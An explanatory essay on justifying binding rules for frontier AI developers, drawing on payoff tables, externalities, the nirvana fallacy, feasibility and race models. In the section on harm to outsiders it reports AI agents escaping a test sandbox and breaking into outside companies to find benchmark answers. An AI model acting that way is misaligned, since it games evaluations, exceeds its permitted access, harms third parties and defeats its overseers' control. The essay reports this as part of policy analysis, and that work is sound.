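# Justifying Binding Rules for AI Developers: Evidence on Competitive Incentives and Comparison of Feasible Institutions

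## The case for binding rules, stated step by step

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety effort consists of its decisions about how long to test a new model, how many staff and how much computing power to put into reducing harm, and whether to hold back a release. A binding rule is a legal requirement on these companies, with penalties for breach, whereas a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels them to make. The most common argument for binding rules is about competition.

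In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state AI safety law, uses a hypothetical example to show how competition can shorten testing. Company A tests a model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then tests its next model for three months, the one after that for two, and the following one for one. Neither company wants to cause harm, but each loses business by being careful.

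Many people inside the industry agree that competitive pressure is a problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 which cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. The signatories disagreed about what to do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. A signatory from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. The case for a law therefore requires several steps beyond the belief that rivalry is dangerous.

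### Five claims

1. Developers create serious risks for other people.
2. Rivalry makes developers take less care than they otherwise would.
3. Voluntary arrangements and existing law do not correct this.
4. A binding rule would change developers' conduct in the right direction.
5. The gains from that rule exceed its costs by more than those of any feasible alternative.

Each claim needs its own evidence. US regulators already use a similar test. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024), staff should describe the problem, explain why markets and other institutions have failed to fix it, and show that a federal rule would do better than realistic alternatives. The test does not require a race between companies, since a factory can poison a river even if it has no competitors.

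### Harm to outsiders

An externality occurs when one party's activity affects others directly and without compensation. The EPA gives the example of a factory whose smoke drifts over people downwind, whom the owner has no reason to consider when deciding how much to produce. An AI developer's hazard externality is the part of the risk it creates that falls on others, which it therefore leaves out of its own calculation. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test and, according to The Decoder, had concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers.

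Such risks can go uncorrected even when a developer has no rivals. Suppose full testing would cost that developer 4 units and prevent accidents with an expected cost of 8, of which 3 would fall on the developer and 5 on everyone else. The developer skips the tests because they cost more than the 3 it would save, even though the total saving, counting everyone, would be 8. Harm to outsiders can therefore justify a rule without any premise about competition.

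The EPA guidelines warn that an externality alone is not enough to justify a rule, because the parties can sometimes resolve the problem by bargaining. For example, a farm and a few neighbours who share a well can agree on how much pesticide the farm sprays. That works when the people affected are few and know what the damage is. The future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack cannot know in advance who they are, so bargaining looks hopeless.

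Liability is a stronger alternative to regulation. If courts reliably made the lone developer pay the other 5, it would run the tests without being ordered to. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors do not all favour the same system. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users, so many victims might never win a case. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by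 Insurance Work?*, used 2025 figures and judged that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups but not the large technology companies. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main distortion but concluded that it was not.

### A race between two developers

The next step adds a rival and drops the direct cost of testing, so that competition is the only reason to cut corners. The market is worth 12. If A and B launch together, each takes 6. If one tests briefly and launches first, it takes 10 and the other takes 2. Each briefly tested model carries an expected accident cost of 3 to each company, because a disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. It also carries an expected cost of 5 to outsiders. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and omits the cost to outsiders because neither company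 counts it.

| | B tests in full | B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A tests briefly** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If company B tests in full, company A gets 7 by testing briefly and 6 by testing in full. If B tests briefly, A gets 0 by testing briefly and −1 by testing in full. Brief testing gives A more either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore test briefly and get 0, although both would prefer to test in full and get 6 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Without B, A would get 12 with full tests and 9 with brief ones, so it would test in full. In this example, rivalry alone causes the cut in testing.

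Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A should be careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when only A is, *c* when only B is, and *d* when neither is. With the numbers above the left side comes to 7*p* − 1 and the right side to 7*p*. No amount of trust closes that gap.

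Changing one payoff removes the dilemma. Suppose that a company that cuts its tests while its rival does not loses some of its best researchers, which lowers its payoff by 2, to 5. The right side falls to 5*p*, and care is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. If both companies are careful, neither now has a reason to deviate. The same is true if both are careless, because a company that switches to care alone still gets −1 instead of 0. They lack confidence in each other, which a credible promise might provide. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Askell and colleagues point out that it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

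A legal penalty, by contrast, applies to a careless company whatever its rival does. A fine of 2 for brief testing lowers the payoff of 7 to 5 and the payoff of 0 to −2, so full testing becomes the better choice in every case. Any fine above 1 is enough if the authority catches every breach. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed 4.

### Why rivalry decides the kind of remedy

The lone careless developer has nobody to make an agreement with and no wish to change. Damages, compulsory insurance or a direct order would help by changing its incentives. The two racing companies already want the outcome in which both are careful and would sign a contract to get it, but in the United States the law may stand in their way. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint safety testing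 and information sharing even where these would plainly help.

A race also weakens any measure that applies to only one competitor. If only A faces a fine, A tests in full while B cuts its tests and gets 7. Outsiders lose 5 instead of the 10 they would lose if both developers were careless, but A ends up with −1 and so has a strong reason to lobby against the fine or move abroad. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing labs, likewise finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule that sets the same limit for every competitor at once.

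Ending the race would not necessarily protect the public. If full testing has a direct cost of 7 to each company, both now get −1 if they test in full and 0 if they test briefly, so they would agree to test briefly. With outsiders' losses included, the totals are −2 for full testing and −10 for brief testing. An agreement among developers removes the contest effect, the extra incentive to move fast that comes from beating rivals to a prize, but leaves the hazard externality unchanged.

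### Telling rivalry apart from other causes

It is an open question whether real developers face the incentives in the table, as Askell and colleagues said of AI races generally. The table assumes a large reward for going first, but in many industries later entrants do well by copying the leader and avoiding its mistakes. Competition can also make developers more careful. Trout argues that a lab that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so rivals have good reason to work on that. But work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage in the market. Evidence from other industries is thin. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted that finding.

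The claim about rivalry is causal. It compares what a developer did with what the same developer would have done if its rivals had been slower or absent. One can work out this counterfactual in a payoff table by deleting company B, but no one can remove Google from the real market to observe it.

An episode from April 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether competition has shortened safety testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI now gave safety testers days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, as it raced to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. This seems to fit Bores's account, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, described a growing suite of automated evaluations that the company had built to keep up with more frequent model updates.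 If software now does overnight what used to take people weeks, testing would have become shorter even without competitors.

This is confounding, in which some other factor moves together with the suspected cause and produces the same effect. Progress in AI reasoning is a plausible confounder, since it let every lab launch more often and also pushed testing towards automation. But OpenAI may have automated its tests because competitors forced the faster pace. In that case, rivalry acts partly through automation, and an analyst who controlled for automation would hide part of rivalry's effect. Days of testing are also a poor measure of safety effort, because they don't show what the tests covered or what the company did with the results. OpenAI also reserves the right in its document to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject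 to conditions such as a public acknowledgement. That shows the company planning for pressure from rivals, but doesn't show that it gave in.

Selection can also bias the evidence. Reporters cover shortened testing when testers complain, but they have nothing to write about when a company keeps to its six months of testing. Press reports would therefore show developers cutting tests amid competition even if competition had no effect. The companies at the frontier are also a selected group. More cautious companies may have fallen behind and dropped out of view, leaving those that take risks more by temperament than because of competitive pressure.

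Cases that seem to contradict the argument deserve the same scrutiny. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have paused. Yet neither company stopped developing, and OpenAI might have paused for longer if it had no competitor behind it. The head of an AI safety nonprofit thought that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, which is a real example of the changed payoff from the stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence on the general question remains limited.

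### From a diagnosis to a rule

Even firm proof that rivalry lowers care would not settle the three claims about institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of the measures' long-term effect, good or bad. Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and market forces already keep drug companies, which also profit from speed, from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the cost of failure.

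A binding rule can also fail to work as intended. Regulators who cannot measure how risky a model is may make the rule too strict or too lax, and developers may relocate. Legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. For instance, a rule that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them becomes less effective once developers make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run.

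A rule, as it would work in practice, must offer a better balance of costs and benefits than the feasible alternatives. Condemning the present arrangement because it falls short of an ideal regulator is the nirvana fallacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* explains that US agencies must weigh "potentially effective and reasonably feasible" alternatives when they propose major rules, and the EPA has its staff assess at least one stricter and one looser version of the option they favour. For AI, the range of alternatives is roughly as follows.

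- **Voluntary promise:** a developer announces what it will test for and when it will hold a model back, and no law penalises it for changing its mind.
- **Disclosure duty:** the law makes the developer publish its safety plans or report serious incidents, and leaves most of the content of those plans to the developer.
- **Compulsory audit:** an outside examiner checks the developer's tests and safeguards, whether the developer likes it or not.
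- **Licence:** nobody may release a model, or in stricter versions train one, until an authority has approved it.
- **Speed limit:** a cap restricts how fast developers may advance.

One company can be subject to several of these at once. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a promise, and the company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

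The regimes act on different parts of the payoff table. A promise doesn't change the payoffs and can help only by raising one company's confidence in the other, which may be enough in the stag hunt but is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Disclosure and audits give a company some evidence for that confidence, and bad publicity may reduce the payoff of 7. A licence removes brief testing as an option, provided the authority can tell a full test from a brief one. A speed limit reduces the reward for launching first. If nobody can launch early, a company that cuts its tests while its rival is careful gets 3 instead of 6, so it no longer has a reason to cut them.

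Even a limit on the pace of AI development could in principle be voluntary. In September 2026, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that independent third parties could verify. The signatories added that they did not see such an agreement as a replacement for government action, but expected government action to come too slowly.

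## How to compare a proposed institution with its alternatives

The signatories of the September 2026 statement wanted the labs to agree on a pace before governments acted. They were comparing two real institutions, each with known weaknesses. Many arguments about AI policy skip that comparison. They show that companies do a job badly and conclude that a government agency should do it instead. Economists have debated whether that conclusion follows since the 1960s, when the job was paying for scientific research.

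### Arrow, Demsetz and the market for research

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) argues that a competitive market would spend too little on invention. Research is risky, and inventors cannot fully insure against failure, because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed. They also capture only part of a discovery's value, since using it usually reveals some of it to others. Information costs very little to pass on, so ideally everyone would have it free, but then nobody would have a reason to produce it. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what a discovery is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the buyer has it without paying.

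Arrow concluded that research would get the right amount of money only if the state, or another body that does not have to make a profit, paid for it.

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected to this last step. He accepted that markets fall short of an ideal, but denied that examining markets alone could show whether a government would come closer to it. He called this mistake the "nirvana approach", which gave economists the term nirvana fallacy. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce borrowed an illustration from the economist George Stigler. The judge of a singing competition hears the first of two singers make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

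Demsetz found three fallacies in judging existing institutions against an ideal. The "grass is always greener" fallacy assumes that an alternative must be better because the existing arrangement has flaws. The "free lunch" fallacy ignores what an improvement would cost. Arrow had pointed out that the economy lacks many of the contracts through which inventors could pass their risks to other people. Demsetz replied that such contracts are expensive to set up, and that doing without them wastes nothing if they cost more than they are worth, just as mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because extracting it would cost too much. The "people could be different" fallacy treats ordinary human failings as defects of one system when they would affect any system. For example, people take less care when they have insurance. Officials have failings too, and Demsetz thought that politicians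 held back postal improvements because layoffs might lose them votes.

The criticism is partly unfair to Arrow, who wrote that markets underinvest "as compared with an ideal" and so made no mistake on that point. He also spent his last pages on the government's problems, asking how it would decide what to spend, how it would keep contractors efficient while covering their costs, and what motives would guide officials in choosing projects. In a comment printed after the paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the government had behaved as a buyer. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps had aircraft companies build prototypes at their own expense and then flew them against one another. Its successor, the Air Force, chose between drawings and paid for the development. Companies made optimistic estimates, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic ones.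 Demsetz wanted this sort of evidence. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account, Demsetz acknowledged Arrow's closing pages but complained that they had not led Arrow to reconsider his charge that the market was inefficient.

Demsetz's argument can also be taken too far. Anyone who presumes that whatever exists is efficient skips the comparison, as the judge did, but in favour of the first singer. Demsetz only supposed that the missing contracts cost too much. The Fraser Institute chapter calls their absence a market success, on the grounds that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. Yet it also mentions that the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, four years after Demsetz wrote. A market may be missing only because nobody has built it yet.

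### Zhang's charge against AI governance

Zhang (2025), a legal scholar, argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that AI policy proposals commit all three fallacies. He finds the first in proposals for licences, audits and regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing products under supervision). He says their advocates point to companies' profit motive but do not show that officials, who know less and react slowly, would do better. He makes the same criticism of rules that put a human in charge of an automated decision. He argues that people forgive human errors more readily than a machine's, and that human intervention can backfire. His example of backfiring is Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of black Vikings and a female pope after developers trained it to be more inclusive.

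Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. He considers Article 4 a zero-risk standard because it prohibits such a long list of outputs. He expects chatbots to refuse many harmless requests as a result, but gives no figures for how often this happens. He sees the third fallacy in proposals to legally require language models to tell the truth, because they assume a world where people never speak carelessly. He also sees it in rules that require AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than human decision-makers can explain theirs.

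The charge about licences is valid only against advocates who examine the companies' faults without also examining the regulator. Some researchers have examined both. Zhang himself cites an article by Neel Guha and colleagues on whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI are technically and institutionally feasible.

Zhang also argues that policymakers should compare AI with the real world, which is already full of risks. This makes sense when a machine replaces a person at the same task, since the person's error rate is then the right baseline. It is less helpful when AI adds a new danger. A town with a dirty river still gains if the next factory filters its waste. Whether to require the filter depends on how much harm it prevents and what it costs.

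### Obscure, mismatched and irrelevant comparisons

Ingham and Wiens, in *Making fair comparisons in political theory*, offer a more exact way to find such mistakes. They divide any scenario into an arrangement, A, operating in a context, C, and write the pair as ⟨A, C⟩. The arrangement is the institution, meaning the rules that turn people's choices into outcomes. The context is everything else that affects the result, such as people's motives, knowledge and resources. In one of their examples, a committee of three chooses between two job applicants by majority vote. The voting rule is the arrangement, and the members' preferences are part of the context. If the vote was two to one and a member of the majority changed her mind, the same rule would pick the other applicant.

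A comparison is obscure when it leaves one of the alternatives vague. The philosopher Jason Brennan compared existing democracies with "epistocracy", a system that gives more power to people with knowledge and good faith. This describes an aim without specifying a voting rule. A test of basic facts about climate change and a graduate exam in microeconomics would let different people vote, so epistocracy might look better than democracy under one test and worse under the other.

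A mismatched comparison puts the two arrangements in different contexts. Simon Caney, a political theorist, argued for elected global institutions partly because national governments may not want to pursue worldwide justice. He also assumed that a strong global civil society would hold the new institutions to that goal. Ingham and Wiens reply that the same civil society could put pressure on national governments. The faulty inference has this form:

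⟨A, C⟩ is better than ⟨A′, C′⟩.
Therefore, A is better than A′.

We can illustrate why it is invalid with invented scores for licensing (A) and self-regulation (A′), where a higher score means a better outcome for society.

| | Conscientious, well-informed people | People with ordinary motives and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | 9 | 3 |
| **Self-regulation** | 10 | 5 |

An advocate who imagines conscientious officials and ordinary companies compares 9 with 5 and concludes that licensing is better. Yet self-regulation has the higher score in both columns. The advocate's difference of 4 is the sum of two effects:

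9 − 5 = (9 − 10) + (10 − 5) = −1 + 5

Switching to licensing made the outcome worse by 1, while switching to better people improved it by 5. Writing V for the score, the general version is

V(A, C) − V(A′, C′) = [V(A, C) − V(A′, C)] + [V(A′, C) − V(A′, C′)]

Only the first bracket measures the difference between the institutions. Licensing could be better in both columns if the scores were different, but we could not tell that from comparing 9 with 5 either.

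Arrow made a properly matched comparison in the paper that Demsetz attacked. He asked whether a monopoly or a competitive industry offers the greater reward for inventing a cheaper production method, and he kept demand and costs the same in both cases. Suppose customers buy 20 − *p* units at price *p*, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from 10 to 8. A competitive industry sells 10 units at a price of 10, so an outside inventor can charge it a royalty of 2 per unit and earn 20. The invention raises a monopolist's profit from 25 to 36, a gain of only 11. Because nothing else differs, the gap must come from market structure.

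A fair comparison assumes that people have the same basic motives under each institution but allows their behaviour to differ. Ingham and Wiens illustrate this with a dispute about the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that laissez-faire capitalism could not guarantee everyone a decent minimum. Christopher Freiman accused him of assuming that citizens would be public-spirited only in the egalitarian society he preferred. If citizens were equally public-spirited under laissez-faire, Freiman argued, the government could email the rich and ask them to send money to the poor. Ingham and Wiens answer that Rawls gave people the same basic motive in both societies, a readiness to follow whatever principles of justice their society publicly recognises, and that the difference in behaviour came from the institutions.

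A supporter of licensing may predict that an official will block a model that a company would release. But the supporter has to base that prediction on the official's situation, such as the blame the official would face after a disaster, rather than assume that officials are better people than those who run companies.

A comparison is irrelevant if it judges both arrangements in the same context but that context doesn't fit the question. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked his readers whether they would rather run a camping trip on socialist or capitalist lines, and drew conclusions about whole societies. David Schmidtz replied that a better model would be "a campground where strangers come and go". A critic also has to identify correctly which question a comparison is meant to answer. Someone who only wants to describe a perfect society may compare institutions under perfect conditions, but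 it is a mistake to use the result to choose a law for the actual world.

Ingham and Wiens wrote for political theorists, who, they say, do not usually make causal claims. Arguments for AI laws contain many causal claims, so they must also meet ordinary standards of evidence.

### What counts as feasible

Demsetz asked for comparisons between real alternatives, but a proposed law doesn't exist yet, so somebody has to judge whether people could set it up and keep it working. *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and then distinguishes two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test, which a proposal fails if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of nature. The second ranks proposals by their probability of success given softer constraints, such as money, culture and existing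 institutions. A plan for a world government to license every AI model passes the first test, because no law of nature prevents it, but ranks far below a national licence on the second.

In Lawford-Smith's later version of this account, feasibility depends on the chance of success if someone tries. David Estlund's example shows why the condition matters. Dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, but you will almost certainly never do it. If unwillingness made an action infeasible, legislators could excuse their failure to pass a law by saying that they would never vote for it. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that people often count willingness when they talk about feasibility. For instance, a former Indian civil servant said that India could not feasibly go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because doing so would severely constrain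 its growth.

Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that both sides are right because judgements of feasibility have several uses, including assigning blame and predicting what will happen. Comparing institutions mainly requires prediction. A legislature that could pass a strict law but does not intend to may deserve blame, but an adviser choosing between measures that could take effect next year should still exclude that law.

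Wiens builds his own account on the production possibility frontier, which economists use to mark the limit of what an economy can produce with its resources. He counts money, technology, institutional capacity and motivation as resources. People can convert some of these into others, as when a government spends money on training inspectors, but each conversion uses up something that could have served another purpose. A goal is feasible only if people can attain enough resources to meet all its requirements at once. He imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to reach each of these figures separately but not all four together.

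An AI licensing office could run into the same problem. It would need examiners who understand frontier models and enough votes in the legislature, but salaries high enough to attract people from the labs might lose the bill some of those votes. Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the feasibility frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term, and advises political philosophers to study actual social failures instead of using distant ideals as a guide.

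Southwood and Wiens argue in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* that an outcome can happen without having been feasible beforehand. In their view, something is feasible only if achieving it would not be a fluke, and flukes do happen. You might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, but you did not have the ability to do it. Campaigners often argue that today's ambitious proposals may be feasible because the abolition of the slave trade also once seemed impossible. Southwood and Wiens do not claim that abolition was a fluke, only that the fact that it happened does not prove it was feasible. For AI, this means that one successful regulator in another industry is weak evidence that a legislature could repeat the success. An advocate needs to explain what made that regulator work and show that the same conditions hold for AI.

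Oliver Williamson added the cost of switching arrangements to the comparison. Under his remediableness test, an existing arrangement counts as efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain. Suppose self-regulation is worth 5 and a working licence would be worth 8. If setting up the licence costs 4, it fails the test because that exceeds the gain of 3.

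The test can count an existing arrangement as efficient partly because companies lobbied so hard against reform that it became too expensive. Williamson reduced this problem by treating efficiency as a presumption that critics could rebut, but the test still favours existing arrangements.

### Rewriting a bad argument

"Licensing beats self-regulation because companies seek profit" is a common argument in AI policy. Companies do seek profit, but they will also do so under a licence, by showing examiners their most flattering results and lobbying for easy tests. Because the argument counts the profit motive only against self-regulation and ignores officials' motives, its comparison is mismatched and it commits Demsetz's "people could be different" fallacy. It is also obscure, because "licensing" could mean approval before a company trains a model or before it releases one, and "self-regulation"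 might or might not leave the company liable in court. It treats licensing as a free lunch by omitting the examiners' salaries and the benefits lost when useful models are delayed. If "licensing" means an agency with access to every lab in the world, the argument is also irrelevant to a legislator drafting a law for one country.

A fair comparison begins by describing both arrangements. Under licensing, a national office must approve each frontier model before release. Under self-regulation, the company decides whether to release a model and pays damages if it loses in court. In both cases managers want profit and a good reputation, officials want job security and public approval, and the companies understand their models better than the officials do. Voters notice disasters more than delays, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

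Suppose that companies want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and that each dangerous release costs society 50. Under self-regulation, the companies recognise 8 of the dangerous models but hold back only 4, because holding back loses customers. They release the other 6, at a cost of 300. Under licensing, the office's examiners recognise only 7 of the dangerous models, but they block all 7 because they would be blamed for a disaster. The other 3 are released, at a cost of 150. The office also wrongly delays 30 safe models, at a cost of 2 each, and spends 40 on its operations. Licensing therefore costs 250 in total, 50 less than self-regulation, even though the examiners are less expert than the companies.

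If the examiners recognised only 5 of the 10, the total under the licence would rise to 350 and self-regulation would be better. In general, the licence wins when

(*k*<sub>L</sub> − *k*<sub>S</sub>) × *H* > *D* + *R*

where *k*<sub>L</sub> and *k*<sub>S</sub> are the numbers of dangerous models stopped under licensing and self-regulation, *H* is the harm from each dangerous release, *D* is the cost of delaying safe models, and *R* is the cost of running the office. In the first case 3 × 50 = 150, which is more than 60 + 40 = 100.

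The original argument then becomes roughly this: "In this country, requiring a licence before release would stop enough additional dangerous models to outweigh the delays and running costs, even with examiners who know less than the companies and worry about being blamed." One can look for evidence on each part of this claim.

In the same example, a third arrangement would require companies to hand over all their test results and have the office block every model that looks dangerous. The office could stop 8 models if companies tested as thoroughly as before, but a company that expects bad results to block its launch has less reason to look for them, so the number could be lower. Companies' own precautions could also change under an ordinary licence. They might grow because an examiner is watching, or shrink because managers leave safety to the office.

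### The same test for the critics

Opponents of regulation often make the same mistake in reverse, arguing that self-regulation is better because officials lack expertise. Officials in the example do lack expertise, but the licence still keeps more dangerous models off the market because expertise is only one factor in the result.

Zhang makes a stronger claim for markets, writing that AI companies "under sufficient market forces" will make their systems less risky "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". He cites as support a book on competition by Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, whose subtitle refers to "free market mythology", and his own earlier article about regulating chatbot output. He presents no measurements of what developers do about dangers that their customers never see.

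By Ingham and Wiens's standard, "sufficient market forces" is obscure until someone says how much competition is sufficient. The claim may also assume that companies will protect strangers when the market gives them little reason to. Zhang comes close to conceding this when he says that self-regulation works especially well where users can see the improvement. But users can't easily see whether a chatbot would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, and most of the harm from such an attack would fall on other people. Market forces also acted on the two racing developers in the earlier payoff table, and led them to cut their tests.

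Evidence could support Zhang's view if it showed that customers leave developers after safety failures that hurt only outsiders, or that developers with more rivals spend more on preventing such failures. Until someone shows either effect, the market he favors remains an untested alternative.

Peirce's SEC speech makes a better argument for leaving a decision to the market. The commission had just proposed to exempt some small companies from hiring an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. She argued that an investor in a small biotech company might reasonably prefer to spend the money on another scientist and accept the risk. This argument works because the investor who saves the money also bears the risk, so it does not apply to a hazard externality, where the developer saves the money and someone else may suffer the accident.

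### Who should have to prove what

Good evidence on these questions may take years to arrive, and until then much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Demsetz and Williamson place it on whoever wants to replace an existing arrangement. The precautionary principle eases that burden. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stricter versions of the principle require developers to prove that a new technology is safe. In 2024 and 2025, California's legislators and their critics fought over how much evidence an AI law needed.

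Irreversible harm changes the calculation because waiting keeps a choice open. Arrow made this point about environmental damage in a 1974 article with Anthony Fisher. Suppose a developer can publish a model for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall it. Publication is worth 10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose the developer could learn for certain from a year of study whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe model to 9. The developer would publish only if the model proved safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

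If the developer could recall the model after the first sign of trouble, limiting the loss to 2, publishing at once would be worth 7.6 and would be better than waiting. Waiting is also worse if the developer learns nothing from the study, because it would then publish a year late, with an expected value of 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 instead of 2. With these numbers, the study needs only about a 13% chance of revealing the truth to justify the delay. A precautionary pause is therefore much easier to defend when its supporters can say what they expect to learn from it.

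Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a model would have helped find a treatment, patients who die during the year of study cannot benefit from it. Rules can also become hard to repeal once an agency and the companies it supervises have adapted to them, although a legislature can reduce this problem by setting an expiry date.

Developers and the supporters of a rule can share the burden of proof. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, and if the public must prove danger before any rule applies, developers have an incentive not to look for evidence of it. But nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so requiring complete proof of safety, the zero-risk standard that Zhang rightly criticises, would amount to a ban. It seems more reasonable to ask developers to show what they tested and what they found, at least where the possible harm is irreversible, and to ask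 the supporters of a rule to show that it would work and what its drawbacks would be.

The amount of proof required to justify a precaution should depend on the stakes. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as a precaution that reliably prevents it, the precaution is worth taking once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. Opponents who insist on evidence that the disaster is more likely than not are raising that threshold to 50%. But large enough imagined losses can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, so supporters need reasons for their probability estimate and evidence that the precaution works. If it would prevent only one disaster in ten, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

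## When rivalry makes developers less careful: the race models

In the payoff table for two developers, cutting tests was the better choice because of the numbers chosen for the table, which a sceptic can reject. In more detailed models, companies choose how careful to be, and the results show what market conditions are needed for competition to make them less careful.

### Racing to the precipice

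Most papers presenting later models cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

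A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost could have an *e* close to 1 without being hostile to its rivals, because its shareholders could lose no more in a disaster than in a bankruptcy.

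Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and *e* is 0.6. If both take every precaution, A wins with a score of −0.2 against B's −0.5, and A gets 1 while B gets 0.4. But B can win by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.7. A can then regain the lead by cutting its own safety slightly, B can cut again, and so on.

The cuts end when B no longer gains by undercutting A. To win, B must be less safe than A by more than the capability gap, Δ, which is 0.3 here. Undercutting therefore gives B at most *s*<sub>A</sub> − Δ, and letting A win gives it *s*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

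*s*<sub>A</sub> = Δ / *e* = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A wins with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. That cuts A's expected payoff from 1 to 0.5 and B's from 0.4 to 0.2. Without B, A would have taken every precaution. A could also have done so with a lead of 0.6 or more, since B would then have had to take too much risk to catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many such races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

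| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability, even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 42% | 67% |

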